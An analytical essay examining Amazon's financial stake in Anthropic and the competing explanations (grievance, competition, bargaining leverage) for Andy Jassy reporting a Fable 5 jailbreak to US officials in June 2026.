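Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 by buying convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares instead of taking repayment. Amazon can exchange its notes at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Those prices are fixed, so the notes gain value as Anthropic does. A $1 million note at $5.05 converts into roughly 198,000 shares, which were worth $16.4 million when Anthropic went public at $83 a share in November 2026.

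In 2026 Amazon instead bought nonvoting preferred stock, whose holders generally get paid before ordinary shareholders if a company is sold or wound up. It spent $5 billion in April and another $5 billion in the funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. That brought its total investment to $18 billion by 30 June, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), which draws on Amazon's quarterly report. The lower figure of $13 billion leaves out the second payment. The June article *Amazon’s Anthropic Stake Skyrockets As the AI Startup Heads for an IPO* (2026) dates that payment to the week before it appeared, so Amazon had almost certainly made it by the time Jassy spoke to officials. Amazon had also promised up to $15 billion more, which becomes available as it delivers computing capacity to Anthropic.

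The value of all this rose very quickly:

| Date | Notes | Stock | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | $42.2bn | $32.0bn | $74.2bn | Anthropic's $380bn valuation in February |
| 30 June 2026 | $97.9bn | $92.5bn | $190.4bn | Anthropic's $965bn valuation in May |
| 19 November 2026 | $128bn | $161bn | $289bn | The $83 share price |

The March figures come from *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). The June figures come from the investment platform INDmoney, which cites Amazon's quarterly filing. The November figures come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

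Amazon's profits include only part of the increase. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion in pre-tax income from outside its ordinary business and attributed most of it to Anthropic. Adding that gain and the $10 billion of new cash to the March figure gives about $138 billion, which is more than $50 billion too low. The rest is the rise in the value of the notes, which Amazon did not include in its profits.

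Amazon's stake in Anthropic was probably worth about $190 billion on 11 June, because the May round had already set the price that Amazon used at the end of June. Outsiders did not know this, but Jassy presumably had better information. A week before Jassy's call, Nolan valued the stake at $135 billion to $160 billion, based on estimates of Amazon's percentage.

### Testing the "drop in the bucket"

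If Jassy's report had reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, Amazon's holding would have fallen by about $19 billion before tax, a substantial sum even for Amazon. AWS, which produces most of Amazon's operating profit, made $16.6 billion in the whole of the second quarter. The two figures are not fully comparable, because AWS earns a profit every quarter and a fall in the holding would not have cost Amazon any cash.

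The $19 billion looks much smaller next to Amazon's market value, which was about $2.77 trillion in early September. It was about 0.7% of that value, and Amazon's shares often move by more than that in a day. On 18 November they rose 3.8%, adding about $107 billion, according to *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion at the IPO* (Liverance, 2026).

Dellinger's phrase in Gizmodo, "a drop in the bucket", fits the cash Amazon had invested, which was about 0.7% of its market value, but not the stake that the cash had bought. That stake was worth about 7% of Amazon's market value in June and about 17% of the assets on its balance sheet. Amazon's second-quarter gain on the stake was nearly twice the combined operating profit of all its businesses.

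So Amazon could easily have survived a bad outcome for Anthropic, but it would have been an expensive one.

### No vote and no sign of a board seat

Amazon has no vote in how Anthropic is run, though reports have differed on whether it has a formal say. In June it held loans and nonvoting stock. When Anthropic listed, Amazon's stock became Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The S-1 is the filing a company must make before selling shares to the American public. A Class N share generally becomes an ordinary voting share if its owner sells it to an unconnected buyer.

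Amazon's 14.6% would not have given it control anyway. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the directors. Amazon can't elect any directors and does not appear to have a board seat by any other route.

Amazon had no vote or board seat at Anthropic, so Jassy had no formal way to delay Fable 5 or order a fix. He could have called Amodei, who had good reason to listen to one of his largest suppliers. But he had no other way to press the matter inside the company, which makes it a little less odd that he raised it outside.

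### What Anthropic pays Amazon

Amazon also earns money as Anthropic's supplier. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would spend more than $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity, much of it using Amazon's Trainium chips. The prospectus puts the binding minimum at $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. Anthropic owes this "regardless of actual usage", so switching off a model does not reduce that minimum.

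Anthropic's minimum spending averages $11 billion a year over the decade, about 6% of AWS's annual sales at their recent rate. If AWS earned its usual margin of roughly 39% on that, it would make a little over $4 billion a year. The real figure could be quite different, because Anthropic need not spend evenly and Amazon first has to pay for the data centres.

The second source of income is the sale of Claude through Bedrock. AWS bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Google and Microsoft have similar arrangements. Anthropic got about 44% of its revenue through the three companies between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

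In their accounts of the filing, EconoTimes and Fortune do not give the percentage of sales Amazon keeps, but we can roughly estimate it for the cloud providers as a group. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, of which 48%, or $7.8 billion, came through cloud marketplaces. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that the fees Anthropic paid these providers rose by $2.7 billion in the same half-year. Total fees must have been at least that large, so if they were all charged on marketplace sales, the providers kept at least a third of what customers paid. Amazon's rate could be higher or lower.

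Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warned that the three companies can see its prices and terms on their platforms, might put their own computing needs first, and could learn things that help their competing products. These warnings confirm that Amazon's interests sometimes conflict with Anthropic's. But they are standard in a prospectus, and companies must disclose risks whether or not anyone has acted on them.

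### Does AWS earn either way?

Amazon had fairly little to lose from the loss of Fable 5 because it gets paid whichever models its customers use. The $110 billion commitment did not depend on Fable 5. Customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout, or choose another company's model on Bedrock, including one from OpenAI, in which Amazon has also invested. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so probably few businesses had come to rely on it.

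Even a much wider shutdown of the same length would have cost AWS little in fees. If every sale of Claude through every cloud had stopped for 19 days, the clouds would have missed about $1.2 billion of business, based on Anthropic's May sales rate of about $47 billion a year. If their fees were a third of that business, they would have lost $400 million, divided among Amazon, Google and Microsoft. AWS's operating profit that quarter was more than 40 times that total.

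Amazon's later results show no visible damage. Customers spent more on Bedrock in the second quarter, which included most of the shutdown, than in all its previous quarters combined. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reported that AWS sales grew 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years. Growth might have been faster without the order. Jassy could not have known these figures in June, but he had good reason to expect that AWS would cope.

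Jassy also seems to believe that Amazon should not depend on any one developer. He told analysts in October that he expected six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years, with most businesses using several, according to a Chinese account of the call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). He added that customers were taking up new AI chips almost as soon as AWS installed them. If that was also true in June, AWS could probably have found other users for much of the capacity it was building for Anthropic.

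That argument does not apply to Amazon's stake in Anthropic, however. When a Bedrock customer moves from Claude to a competitor's model, AWS still gets a fee, but Anthropic, which Amazon partly owns, loses the sale. In May investors valued Anthropic at about 20 times its annual rate of sales. At that multiple, a lasting loss of $1 billion a year in sales would take about $20 billion off Anthropic's value and $4 billion off Amazon's stake. AWS would need many years of fees from selling those customers other models to make up that loss.

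A long ban would also have threatened the AWS commitment. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay its cloud bills while its own customers can leave at any time. Even a contract that requires payment regardless of use depends on the customer's ability to pay, so AWS was well protected against a shutdown lasting weeks but much less so against one that permanently drove away Anthropic's customers.

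### The risk to the share listing

The order came at a bad time for Anthropic's shareholders. By 4 June, just over a week earlier, the company had confidentially filed to list its shares, a procedure that lets regulators review a draft before the public sees it. Investors valuing the shares would now have to consider that officials could take away Anthropic's newest product in an afternoon.

A delay or a lower price would have reduced the value of Amazon's holding. Anthropic would also have had to issue more shares to raise the same amount of money, which would have reduced Amazon's percentage. But Amazon did not plan to sell soon. It expected a lock-up, a period after a listing during which existing investors agree not to sell their shares, and it has since said it is keeping its shares. A dip of a few weeks would not have mattered much to Amazon, but a lasting fall in what investors thought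 Anthropic was worth would have.

This did not happen. Anthropic sold its shares above its proposed range of $70 to $78 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price. Investors bought them even though Lutnick had kept the right to bring back the controls.

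But we should judge Jassy by the risk as it stood on 11 June, when nobody knew how the listing would go. Suppose he saw a 5% chance that his report would lead to a long ban, and that such a ban would cut Anthropic's value by a quarter. Amazon's expected loss would then be 5% of 25% of $190 billion, or about $2.4 billion. These percentages are invented, but they show that even a small chance of a severe response would have made the call costly for Amazon, if Jassy foresaw it.

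A $2.4 billion cost counts most heavily against the grievance explanation, because acting out of resentment would gain Amazon nothing. Jassy may still have been angry enough not to care. The cost is weaker evidence against the competition explanation, because Amazon would have recovered the full amount if pressure on Anthropic had improved its side of the $110 billion contract by a little over 2%. An investor can also accept a loss on one holding to protect something it values more, such as its relations with the government or the security of its customers.

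Fortune reported that the jailbreak came up on an unrelated call. If so, Jassy may not have thought about Amazon's holding at all, and none of this would apply. The $190 billion holding gave him an excellent reason to be careful about what he told the administration, but he may have been careless anyway.

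## Petty or vindictive: resentment of Anthropic's dealings

Amazon's holding in Anthropic gave Jassy a good reason to keep quiet. According to the grievance explanation, he spoke up anyway because he resented the way Anthropic had treated Amazon. For that to be right, four things must be true:

1. Anthropic gave Amazon cause for resentment.
2. Jassy felt that resentment.
3. He saw telling officials about the jailbreak as a way to hurt or warn Anthropic.
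4. He told them for that reason, and not for some other.

Most of the published evidence is about how Anthropic treated Amazon. There is hardly any about what Jassy felt or intended.

### The deals with Google and SpaceX

On 5 May The Information reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic had committed to spend $200 billion with Google over five years. That would be more than 40% of the future cloud sales Google had under contract, according to Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026). Anthropic had promised Google's competitor AWS much less, $100 billion over a decade, as Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) pointed out. The commitments would average $40 billion a year for Google and $10 billion for AWS.

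The gap looks narrower in Anthropic's prospectus. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates binding minimums of about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11 billion for Amazon. The $200 billion report may still have been accurate, since the two Google figures may cover different agreements, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Beyond the minimum, Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, though not all of it to Google. But Jassy's feelings in June would have depended on what he believed then, and the figure in the news was $200 billion.

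As recently as 6 April, Anthropic had called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner". If Google was going to receive up to four times as much money each year as Amazon, Jassy could fairly have questioned that description.

On 6 May Anthropic then agreed to rent more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity from SpaceX at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). SpaceX's prospectus put the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, for capacity at two sites, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. That is $15 billion a year, again more than the average minimum for AWS. By October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business, though either company can cancel during 2027.

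Anthropic had an urgent reason to make the SpaceX deal that had nothing to do with Amazon. Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth but grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Customers were running into usage limits, and SpaceX could supply all of Colossus 1 within the month. Amazon had promised nearly a gigawatt, but only by the end of the year. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* also describes Anthropic as scrambling to meet unexpected demand. Jassy might have disliked the SpaceX deal anyway, but if AWS couldn't deliver enough computers in time, he had little reason to call it a betrayal.

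Amazon wasn't exclusive either. In February it had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, in a deal that included a $100 billion cloud contract. When Amazon made a similar deal with Anthropic two months later, GeekWire wrote that Amazon was "running the same playbook" with both labs.

### Which deal came first

In Gizmodo's telling, Anthropic "pocketed Amazon's support and started shopping around". The dates only partly support this.

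| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Anthropic signs a hosting agreement with Google |
| 6 April | Anthropic announces that it will use several gigawatts of Google's TPUs from 2027 |
| 20 April | Amazon invests $5 billion, and Anthropic commits more than $100 billion to AWS |
| 24 April | News breaks that Google will invest up to $40 billion and supply 5 gigawatts |
| 5 May | The Information reports the $200 billion commitment to Google |
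| 6 May | Anthropic and SpaceX announce their deal |
| Around the end of May | Amazon invests another $5 billion |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy speaks to Bessent |

Amazon knew when it invested in April that Anthropic was buying heavily from its rival Google. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had announced its agreement for Google's chips as its "most significant compute commitment to date". The agreement built on an increase in TPU capacity announced the previous October, Anthropic said. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom, the chip company that was also party to the agreement, had arranged up to $42 billion of credit for Anthropic's chip rent, effective 31 March. When Anthropic (2026) announced the Amazon deal on 20 April, in a statement that quotes Jassy, it mentioned that Claude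 was also available on Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

Amazon may not have known how heavily Anthropic was committing to Google. Amazon announced its investment on a Monday, and by that Friday Google had a deal worth more. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) reported that the deal included 5 gigawatts of capacity, and The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* put the price of that capacity at $200 billion. If Anthropic had kept this from Amazon while taking its money, Jassy would have had a legitimate complaint.

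But much of the Google arrangement was already in place. Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more* cites Bloomberg reporting that the capacity deal expanded an existing agreement with Google and Broadcom. Zinner found in the prospectus that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March, which appears to be the first part of the investment reported on 24 April. A company about to put $5 billion into Anthropic would normally ask about commitments of this size. Nobody has reported what Anthropic told Amazon, so the scale of the deal may still have surprised Amazon.

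The SpaceX deal did come after Amazon's April investment, but Amazon paid its next $5 billion when both that deal and the $200 billion figure were already in the news. The payment is only weak evidence of goodwill, because it was part of the $20 billion that Amazon had promised in April, and Amazon may have been obliged to make it. Still, there is no sign that Amazon tried to withhold it.

### Anthropic's other partners

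The Information's report on how Anthropic treats its partners, which Gizmodo cites in support, is mostly about software companies. *The AI industry's platform trap*, a Decoder article, summarises what seems to be the same report. According to the article, Anthropic approached the design companies Figma and Canva as partners weeks before it launched its own tool, Claude Design. Shortly before the launch, Anthropic added so many features to Claude Design that it competed directly with their products. Figma withdrew, and Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, left Figma's board. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, later said that Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications". Anthropic's Claude Code had earlier begun competing with Cursor, a coding company that buys Anthropic's models.

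Amazon is not among these examples. Figma's grievance was that a partner had become a competitor with little warning, whereas Gizmodo's complaint on Amazon's behalf is that Anthropic also bought from Amazon's competitors, which Anthropic had announced. The report makes it more believable that Anthropic might treat a partner carelessly, but it doesn't show that Anthropic treated Amazon that way.

Jassy can't have been reacting to the article, because The Information posted its summary at 11:35pm Pacific time on 11 June, hours after he had spoken to Bessent. He could have already known the stories in it, though.

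The Decoder's article also describes a possible grievance that fits the date of Jassy's call better than anything in Gizmodo's list. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it quietly reduced the model's performance for customers using it to build their own AI software or hardware. After complaints, it agreed to notify them when this happened. Amazon builds AI models and chips, so it could have been affected, and any annoyance would have been at most two days old when Jassy called. But this is speculation, since there is no report that Jassy or anyone else at Amazon noticed the restriction.

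### Quarrels over Bedrock

The two companies had also argued about Bedrock, the AWS service that sells Claude, according to a late June article in The Information that the newsletter writer Parekh quotes at length in *AI*. The article reports that Anthropic was frustrated by how slowly Bedrock's engineers added new Claude features, and that Amazon's engineers could customise Anthropic's models only to a limited extent. It also reports that AWS executives worried that too many Amazon products ran on Claude, which could make them look like a thin wrapper around another company's technology.

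Anthropic was the irritated party in the argument about features, although small irritations like these would suit the word "petty". Anthropic also had more to complain about in the division of the money, because when AWS sells a Claude model, Anthropic pays for the computing and then hands over half of the remaining gross profit. The April agreement seems to have resolved some of the trouble over features by giving AWS customers access to Anthropic's full developer platform through their existing accounts.

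### Paying by the token

Amazon's best-documented grievance is about price. Amazon uses Claude in its own products, including the coding tool Kiro, the workplace assistant Quick, and Alexa for Shopping. Until now it has paid by the computing hour, but from 2027 it will pay for each token (a small unit of text, often part of a word) that Claude reads or writes. The Information reported this change, citing two people with knowledge of the companies' discussions, and wrote that the new terms made Claude more expensive for Amazon.

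To see why the unit matters, suppose an hour of computing costs Amazon $100 and the new price is $2 per million tokens. Both numbers are made up.

| Tokens processed in the hour | Paying by the hour | Paying by the token |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | $100 | $50 |
| 50 million | $100 | $100 |
| 100 million | $100 | $200 |

When Amazon pays by the hour, it gains from any improvement that gets more tokens out of each hour, but loses money when the computers sit half idle. Paying by the token removes the charge for idle time, but Amazon also stops benefiting when engineers make the system faster. That benefit may be valuable, since AI systems have tended to become more efficient. Whether Amazon's total bill rises depends on the price per token and on how efficiently it would otherwise have used its hours, and neither company has published those figures.

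An Amazon spokesperson said it was "incorrect that changes from our expanded collaboration will increase our costs". Anthropic's spokesperson said that the cost of getting important work done with Claude "falls every generation", and pointed to a November 2025 price cut for its Opus models. Anthropic's reply is about customers in general and does not address Amazon's bill. Amazon's denial is more direct, but few companies would publicly admit to accepting a bad deal.

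Some people at Amazon evidently worried about the cost. One of The Information's sources said the company was considering OpenAI's models and its own Nova models to save money. Another said engineers had already begun to distil Claude, which means training a smaller model on Claude's answers, partly because they feared prices would rise.

### Gizmodo's second article

A week after its first article, Gizmodo reported on the token pricing under the headline *Anthropic Puts the Squeeze on Snitch Amazon CEO*. It opened by saying that snitches "do get squeezed by higher rates", which implies that Anthropic was charging Amazon more because Jassy had gone to the government. That is very unlikely, because Gizmodo then says the companies had renegotiated the contract "earlier this year".

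They had almost certainly done so before June. The Information used the same words, "earlier this year", in late June, which would be an odd way to describe something from the previous fortnight. In the passages that Parekh quotes, it then introduces Jassy's call with "more recently". The spokesperson also referred to "our expanded collaboration". Amazon used "expanded collaboration" in its 20 April announcement for the whole package of investment and cloud spending, so the new pricing was probably part of that package. If so, the companies settled it about seven weeks before Jassy spoke to Bessent, and Anthropic can't have been punishing him for that call.

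The article infers motive in much the same way as Gizmodo's first. In June, Amazon did something that harmed Anthropic, and the writer looked for an earlier injury that would make it revenge. A week later, Anthropic was in the news for something that might harm Amazon, and this time the writer treated Jassy's call as the earlier injury. We can check the order of events in this second case, and the inference fails. This doesn't prove that the first inference was wrong, but it shows how easily a writer can construct a story of revenge when two companies do a lot of business together.

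Dating the contract to April supports the grievance explanation in one respect, since Jassy could have been angry about the new prices by June. But Amazon had agreed to those prices. If they were part of the April deal, Amazon also got a ten-year commitment from Anthropic and the chance to buy more of its shares, which have since risen enormously in value. People sometimes resent terms they have accepted, but less often when the rest of the deal was so good.

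### Other commentators

Gizmodo appears to be alone in arguing that resentment lay behind Jassy's report. The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026) comes closest. It connects the pricing, Amazon's move towards OpenAI and the shutdown of Fable 5, and concludes that the relationship has entered "a new and more adversarial phase". This describes the companies' relationship and would be true whether Jassy acted from anger, caution or alarm. The article also says the timing of the security report "raised questions", but these concern Amazon's plans for a security product, which would be a commercial motive.

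Parekh describes Jassy as possibly "dropping the dime" on Anthropic, slang for informing on someone. But he treats the pricing dispute as ordinary business, and compares it to how Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their partnership as OpenAI grew.

### From Amazon's complaints to Jassy's motive

Amazon had some cause for complaint, then, although less than Gizmodo suggests. It is a long way from there to Jassy's motive.

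Nobody who dealt with Jassy has publicly described him as angry with Anthropic. The people who spoke to The Information about tension at Amazon described the worries of AWS executives and engineers, not his. His public comments have been friendly. In April he said that Anthropic's commitment to Trainium reflected "the progress we've made together on custom silicon", though this is very weak evidence, because chief executives say such things in press releases whatever they feel. Jassy ran AWS for years and might have taken the loss of business to Google personally. But many of the large customers he sold to in those years divide their work among several clouds, so he may have seen it as normal.

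Gizmodo fills this gap largely with metaphor, writing that Anthropic did not want to "go steady", that it "two-timed" its partners, and that it was Amazon's "first love". Because readers expect a jilted lover to be hurt, the comparison makes Jassy's resentment seem established, though nobody has offered evidence of it. Buying from two suppliers is usually an ordinary business decision.

There is even less evidence that Jassy meant the call to hurt or warn Anthropic. The case rests on Gizmodo's suggestion that Amazon "may" have been firing a warning shot, and on the fact that Jassy must have known the administration was already hostile to Anthropic. The reported details suggest otherwise, particularly that Amazon promptly shared its researchers' findings with Anthropic.

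Even if Jassy resented Anthropic and knew that his call would hurt the company, he might have had another reason for making it. A person can dislike a colleague and still report them for something anybody would report. To show that resentment made the difference, we would need some evidence that Jassy would have kept quiet about a similar flaw in a model from a company he liked. No such evidence is public. For example, nobody has reported that Amazon's researchers found a comparable jailbreak in a new OpenAI model and didn't tell the government.

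Jassy made the call on 11 June, two days after Fable 5 came out. News of the Google and SpaceX deals was five weeks old by then, and the new pricing was probably older still. His report therefore came right after the jailbreak and well after the grievances, as we would expect if the jailbreak finding prompted it. He might also have resented the deals and waited for an opportunity, so the timing does not rule out resentment, but it gives us no reason to add resentment to the explanation.

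This explanation requires every one of its steps to be true, so moderate doubts about each make the whole unlikely. If someone were certain that Amazon had been wronged, and gave each of the three remaining steps a 50% chance assuming the earlier ones were true, the explanation would have a one in eight chance of being right. A 50% chance is generous for the claims about what Jassy intended.

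## Competition and bargaining power

Commentators have suggested two commercial reasons Jassy might have wanted Anthropic weakened, neither of which requires him to have been angry with it. They often mention the two together, but each would have led Amazon to want a different outcome. Amazon would have hoped for a long shutdown if it wanted a competing product off the market, but if it wanted leverage over a partner it meant to keep, it needed Anthropic to be worried but still healthy.

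Nobody seems to have argued outright that Amazon was trying to remove a competitor. The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic* comes close, saying the episode raised questions about how Amazon balances investing in Anthropic with building rival models. Gizmodo raises the idea mainly to doubt it, and ends by suggesting leverage as the motive instead.

### Amazon's own models

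Amazon's main family of AI models in June 2026 was Nova. About 50,000 customers were using Nova 2, which Amazon had released in December 2025, while Bedrock as a whole had hundreds of thousands of customers. Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge of Amazon's models and chips, told CNBC in June that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work. He hoped they would be among the leaders within a year.

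A business that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June was therefore unlikely to replace it with Nova. It could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, or try the best model from OpenAI or Google. Taking Fable 5 off the market would have helped Google, Amazon's competitor in cloud computing and chips, more than Nova.

A subtler version of the argument is that Amazon stood to gain if the government held back all the leading developers while Amazon caught up. Jassy did tell Bessent that he was worried about every laboratory's frontier models. Anthropic warned, in a statement quoted by Herrera and Nolan, that applying the Fable 5 standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But Anthropic and OpenAI had together promised to spend about $200 billion with AWS, and Amazon needed both to keep growing. Any Amazon model good enough to catch up would have faced the same standard.

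Amazon released a much stronger model, Ergo, on 1 December. It is open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify it. In Amazon's internal software engineering test (Amazon, 2026), Ergo scored 65.4. Opus 4.8, which Fable 5 customers could fall back on in June, scored 40.8, while Anthropic's current Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 scored 78.7 and 85.3. If Amazon had been selling Ergo in June, it would have had more to gain from the loss of Fable 5.

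Even so, Ergo's closest competitors are probably other open-weight models. Chinese companies currently dominate that market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model, Faster Chip* (2026), a Reuters story.

### Amazon's security agents

Gizmodo also points to an Amazon agent that finds and patches software flaws, but doesn't name it. It almost certainly means AWS Continuum, which Amazon launched on 17 June, five days after the export control order and five days before the article. According to the launch notice from AWS (2026) and a report in SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Continuum to find and fix code vulnerabilities at machine speed* (2026), it works like this:

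1. Continuum gathers the flaws that a customer's existing tools have found, and scans the code for more.
2. It ranks them by the harm an attacker could do, taking into account whether the faulty software is in use and whether an attacker could reach it.
3. It builds a working attack in an isolated test environment, to prove that the flaw is exploitable.
4. It recommends a fix, and can put temporary protections in place while the customer reviews the permanent one.

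Amazon had already released a preview of AWS Security Agent in December 2025 (AWS, 2025). The tool carries out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a customer's own software. Its testing and code-scanning functions are now part of Continuum.

Amazon's Continuum overlaps with Anthropic's Mythos, which became famous for finding and exploiting flaws. Jassy reported a competitor's model to the government six days before Amazon launched Continuum, but the timing may be a coincidence. Amazon announced Continuum at the AWS Summit in New York, which is the kind of event companies generally plan months ahead, and Anthropic chose the release date of Fable 5.

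Fable 5 was also a weak competitor to Continuum, because it routes requests that look like hacking to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was stronger for security work, but Amazon was among the organisations allowed to use it, so the order probably cut off access for Amazon's own security staff.

Continuum may even benefit from Anthropic's progress. It uses frontier models from several companies and picks the best one for each task, SiliconANGLE reported. AWS named Claude Mythos as an example of models that find flaws faster than security teams can deal with them. Continuum is meant to help with that backlog, so better models from Anthropic should increase demand for it. Public alarm about AI hacking also helped promote Continuum, with or without a ban. This would give Amazon a reason to talk about the danger, but Mythos had already caused plenty of alarm since April.

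### What 19 days without Fable 5 could have gained Amazon

The public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days. At Anthropic's May sales rate of $47 billion a year, customers would have spent about $2.4 billion on its models in that time. Suppose losing Fable 5 led them to move 10% of this spending to other companies, and a fifth of the money they moved went to Amazon's own models and security agents. Both assumptions are generous, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days, Opus 4.8 was still available, and AWS was admitting only selected customers to Continuum.

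Amazon would have made about $50 million in extra sales, which is what it takes in every half hour or so. The net gain would have been smaller, because Amazon also sells Claude through Bedrock and would have lost its fees from any Bedrock customers who switched from Claude. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth about $190 billion, so a 0.03% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon about $50 million.

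Jassy could not have known that the shutdown would last only 19 days. On the same assumptions, a year-long ban would have brought Amazon about $940 million in sales, but a 0.5% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon the same amount. A year without its best models would almost certainly have reduced Anthropic's value by more than 0.5%. Dellinger reached a similar conclusion in Gizmodo, though without calculating the amounts.

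### Trainium, TPUs and Anthropic's custom

Dellinger thinks the real rivalry is between Amazon and Google over AI chips. Most companies train and run AI models on Nvidia chips. Amazon designed its Trainium chips, and Google its TPUs, partly to avoid depending on Nvidia, and both also rent their chips to customers.

Large AI developers are especially valuable customers for such chips. Designing a chip costs roughly the same however many the company makes, so a large order spreads that cost over more chips. Customers also have to adapt their software to each type of chip, and many won't do so until somebody has shown that the chip works. A leading developer's success with it is good evidence. When Amazon described Trainium's progress in its second-quarter results, it listed Anthropic and OpenAI first, ahead of companies such as Uber and Pinterest. By then, Amazon's chip business was bringing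 in more than $25 billion a year.

Anthropic was particularly important to Amazon's Trainium chips in June. Anthropic announced that its April agreement covers Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option to buy later generations. According to *$960 Billion* (Ibne Ehsan, 2026), OpenAI has reserved two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, but only from 2027. Anthropic's use of Google's TPUs shows that they are good enough for a leading developer outside Google.

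Because Claude runs on both Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, Anthropic can direct any spending beyond its contractual minimums to whichever company offers better terms. Amazon would have liked Anthropic to do more of its future work on Trainium and less on TPUs, which is a plausible goal if, as claimed, Amazon raised the concerns to gain leverage.

Anthropic has promised AWS far more money over the decade than Amazon has promised Anthropic, so Dellinger's line about reminding Anthropic "who's paying for dinner" gets the relationship partly backwards. Amazon had reason to want more influence over such a large customer, but also to avoid offending it.

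### Amazon's alternatives to Claude

Amazon also had more ordinary ways to put pressure on Anthropic, most obviously by buying and promoting other companies' models. Besides its investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Amazon was selling OpenAI's models on Bedrock by June. It has since added newer models from both companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

Amazon was also looking at OpenAI's models, its own Nova models and distillation as ways to use less Claude internally. The distillation may not have breached Amazon's contract. The Decoder's *Amazon engineers are reportedly distilling Anthropic models to cut costs*, which summarises The Information's reporting, cites a person familiar with the matter who said Amazon had certain rights to do it. Amazon's customers can't do the same through Bedrock's distillation service, which supports Nova and Meta's Llama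 models but not Claude.

These efforts show that Amazon wanted to depend less on Anthropic, but they are weak evidence that Jassy wanted the government to act against the company. A buyer with good alternatives can seek a lower price by threatening to switch, without involving the Treasury Secretary.

Amazon's investment gave it another way to apply pressure. When it announced the April deal, Amazon said up to $20 billion of further funding was "tied to certain commercial milestones". Depending on the contract, it might have been able to bargain over those milestones or over how quickly it supplied extra computing capacity. It could have done either privately and stopped once Anthropic gave way.

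### Whether the call could have worked as a warning

A commercial warning works only if the recipient recognizes it as one and knows what the sender wants. Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so Amodei could have guessed where the government heard of it. But he would also have had to guess whether Amazon wanted Anthropic to, for example, buy fewer TPUs, charge Amazon less for Claude, or test the safeguards better. The natural way to read a report about a jailbreak is as a request to fix it, which Anthropic did by training a new classifier.

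There is no direct evidence for the leverage claim. The lack of a reported threat doesn't refute it, since executives rarely put threats into words. An explicit demand would have been embarrassing or worse if it leaked, and Amodei knew which matters were in dispute between the companies. There is also no sign that Amazon got what it supposedly wanted. The $110 billion minimum in Anthropic's prospectus is close to the "more than $100 billion" that the company had announced in April, before Jassy's call.

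The sender of a warning also needs to control how severe the response is, and Jassy had very little control over that. The government's response depended partly on the National Security Agency's lobbying, the other companies' calls and Anthropic's own conduct on 12 June, so Jassy could not choose whether it would be a stern telephone call or a worldwide shutdown.

Jassy could not end the shutdown either. Even if Anthropic had offered Amazon better terms on 13 June, Lutnick would still have decided when Fable 5 came back. That made the shutdown much less useful to Amazon as pressure in a negotiation.

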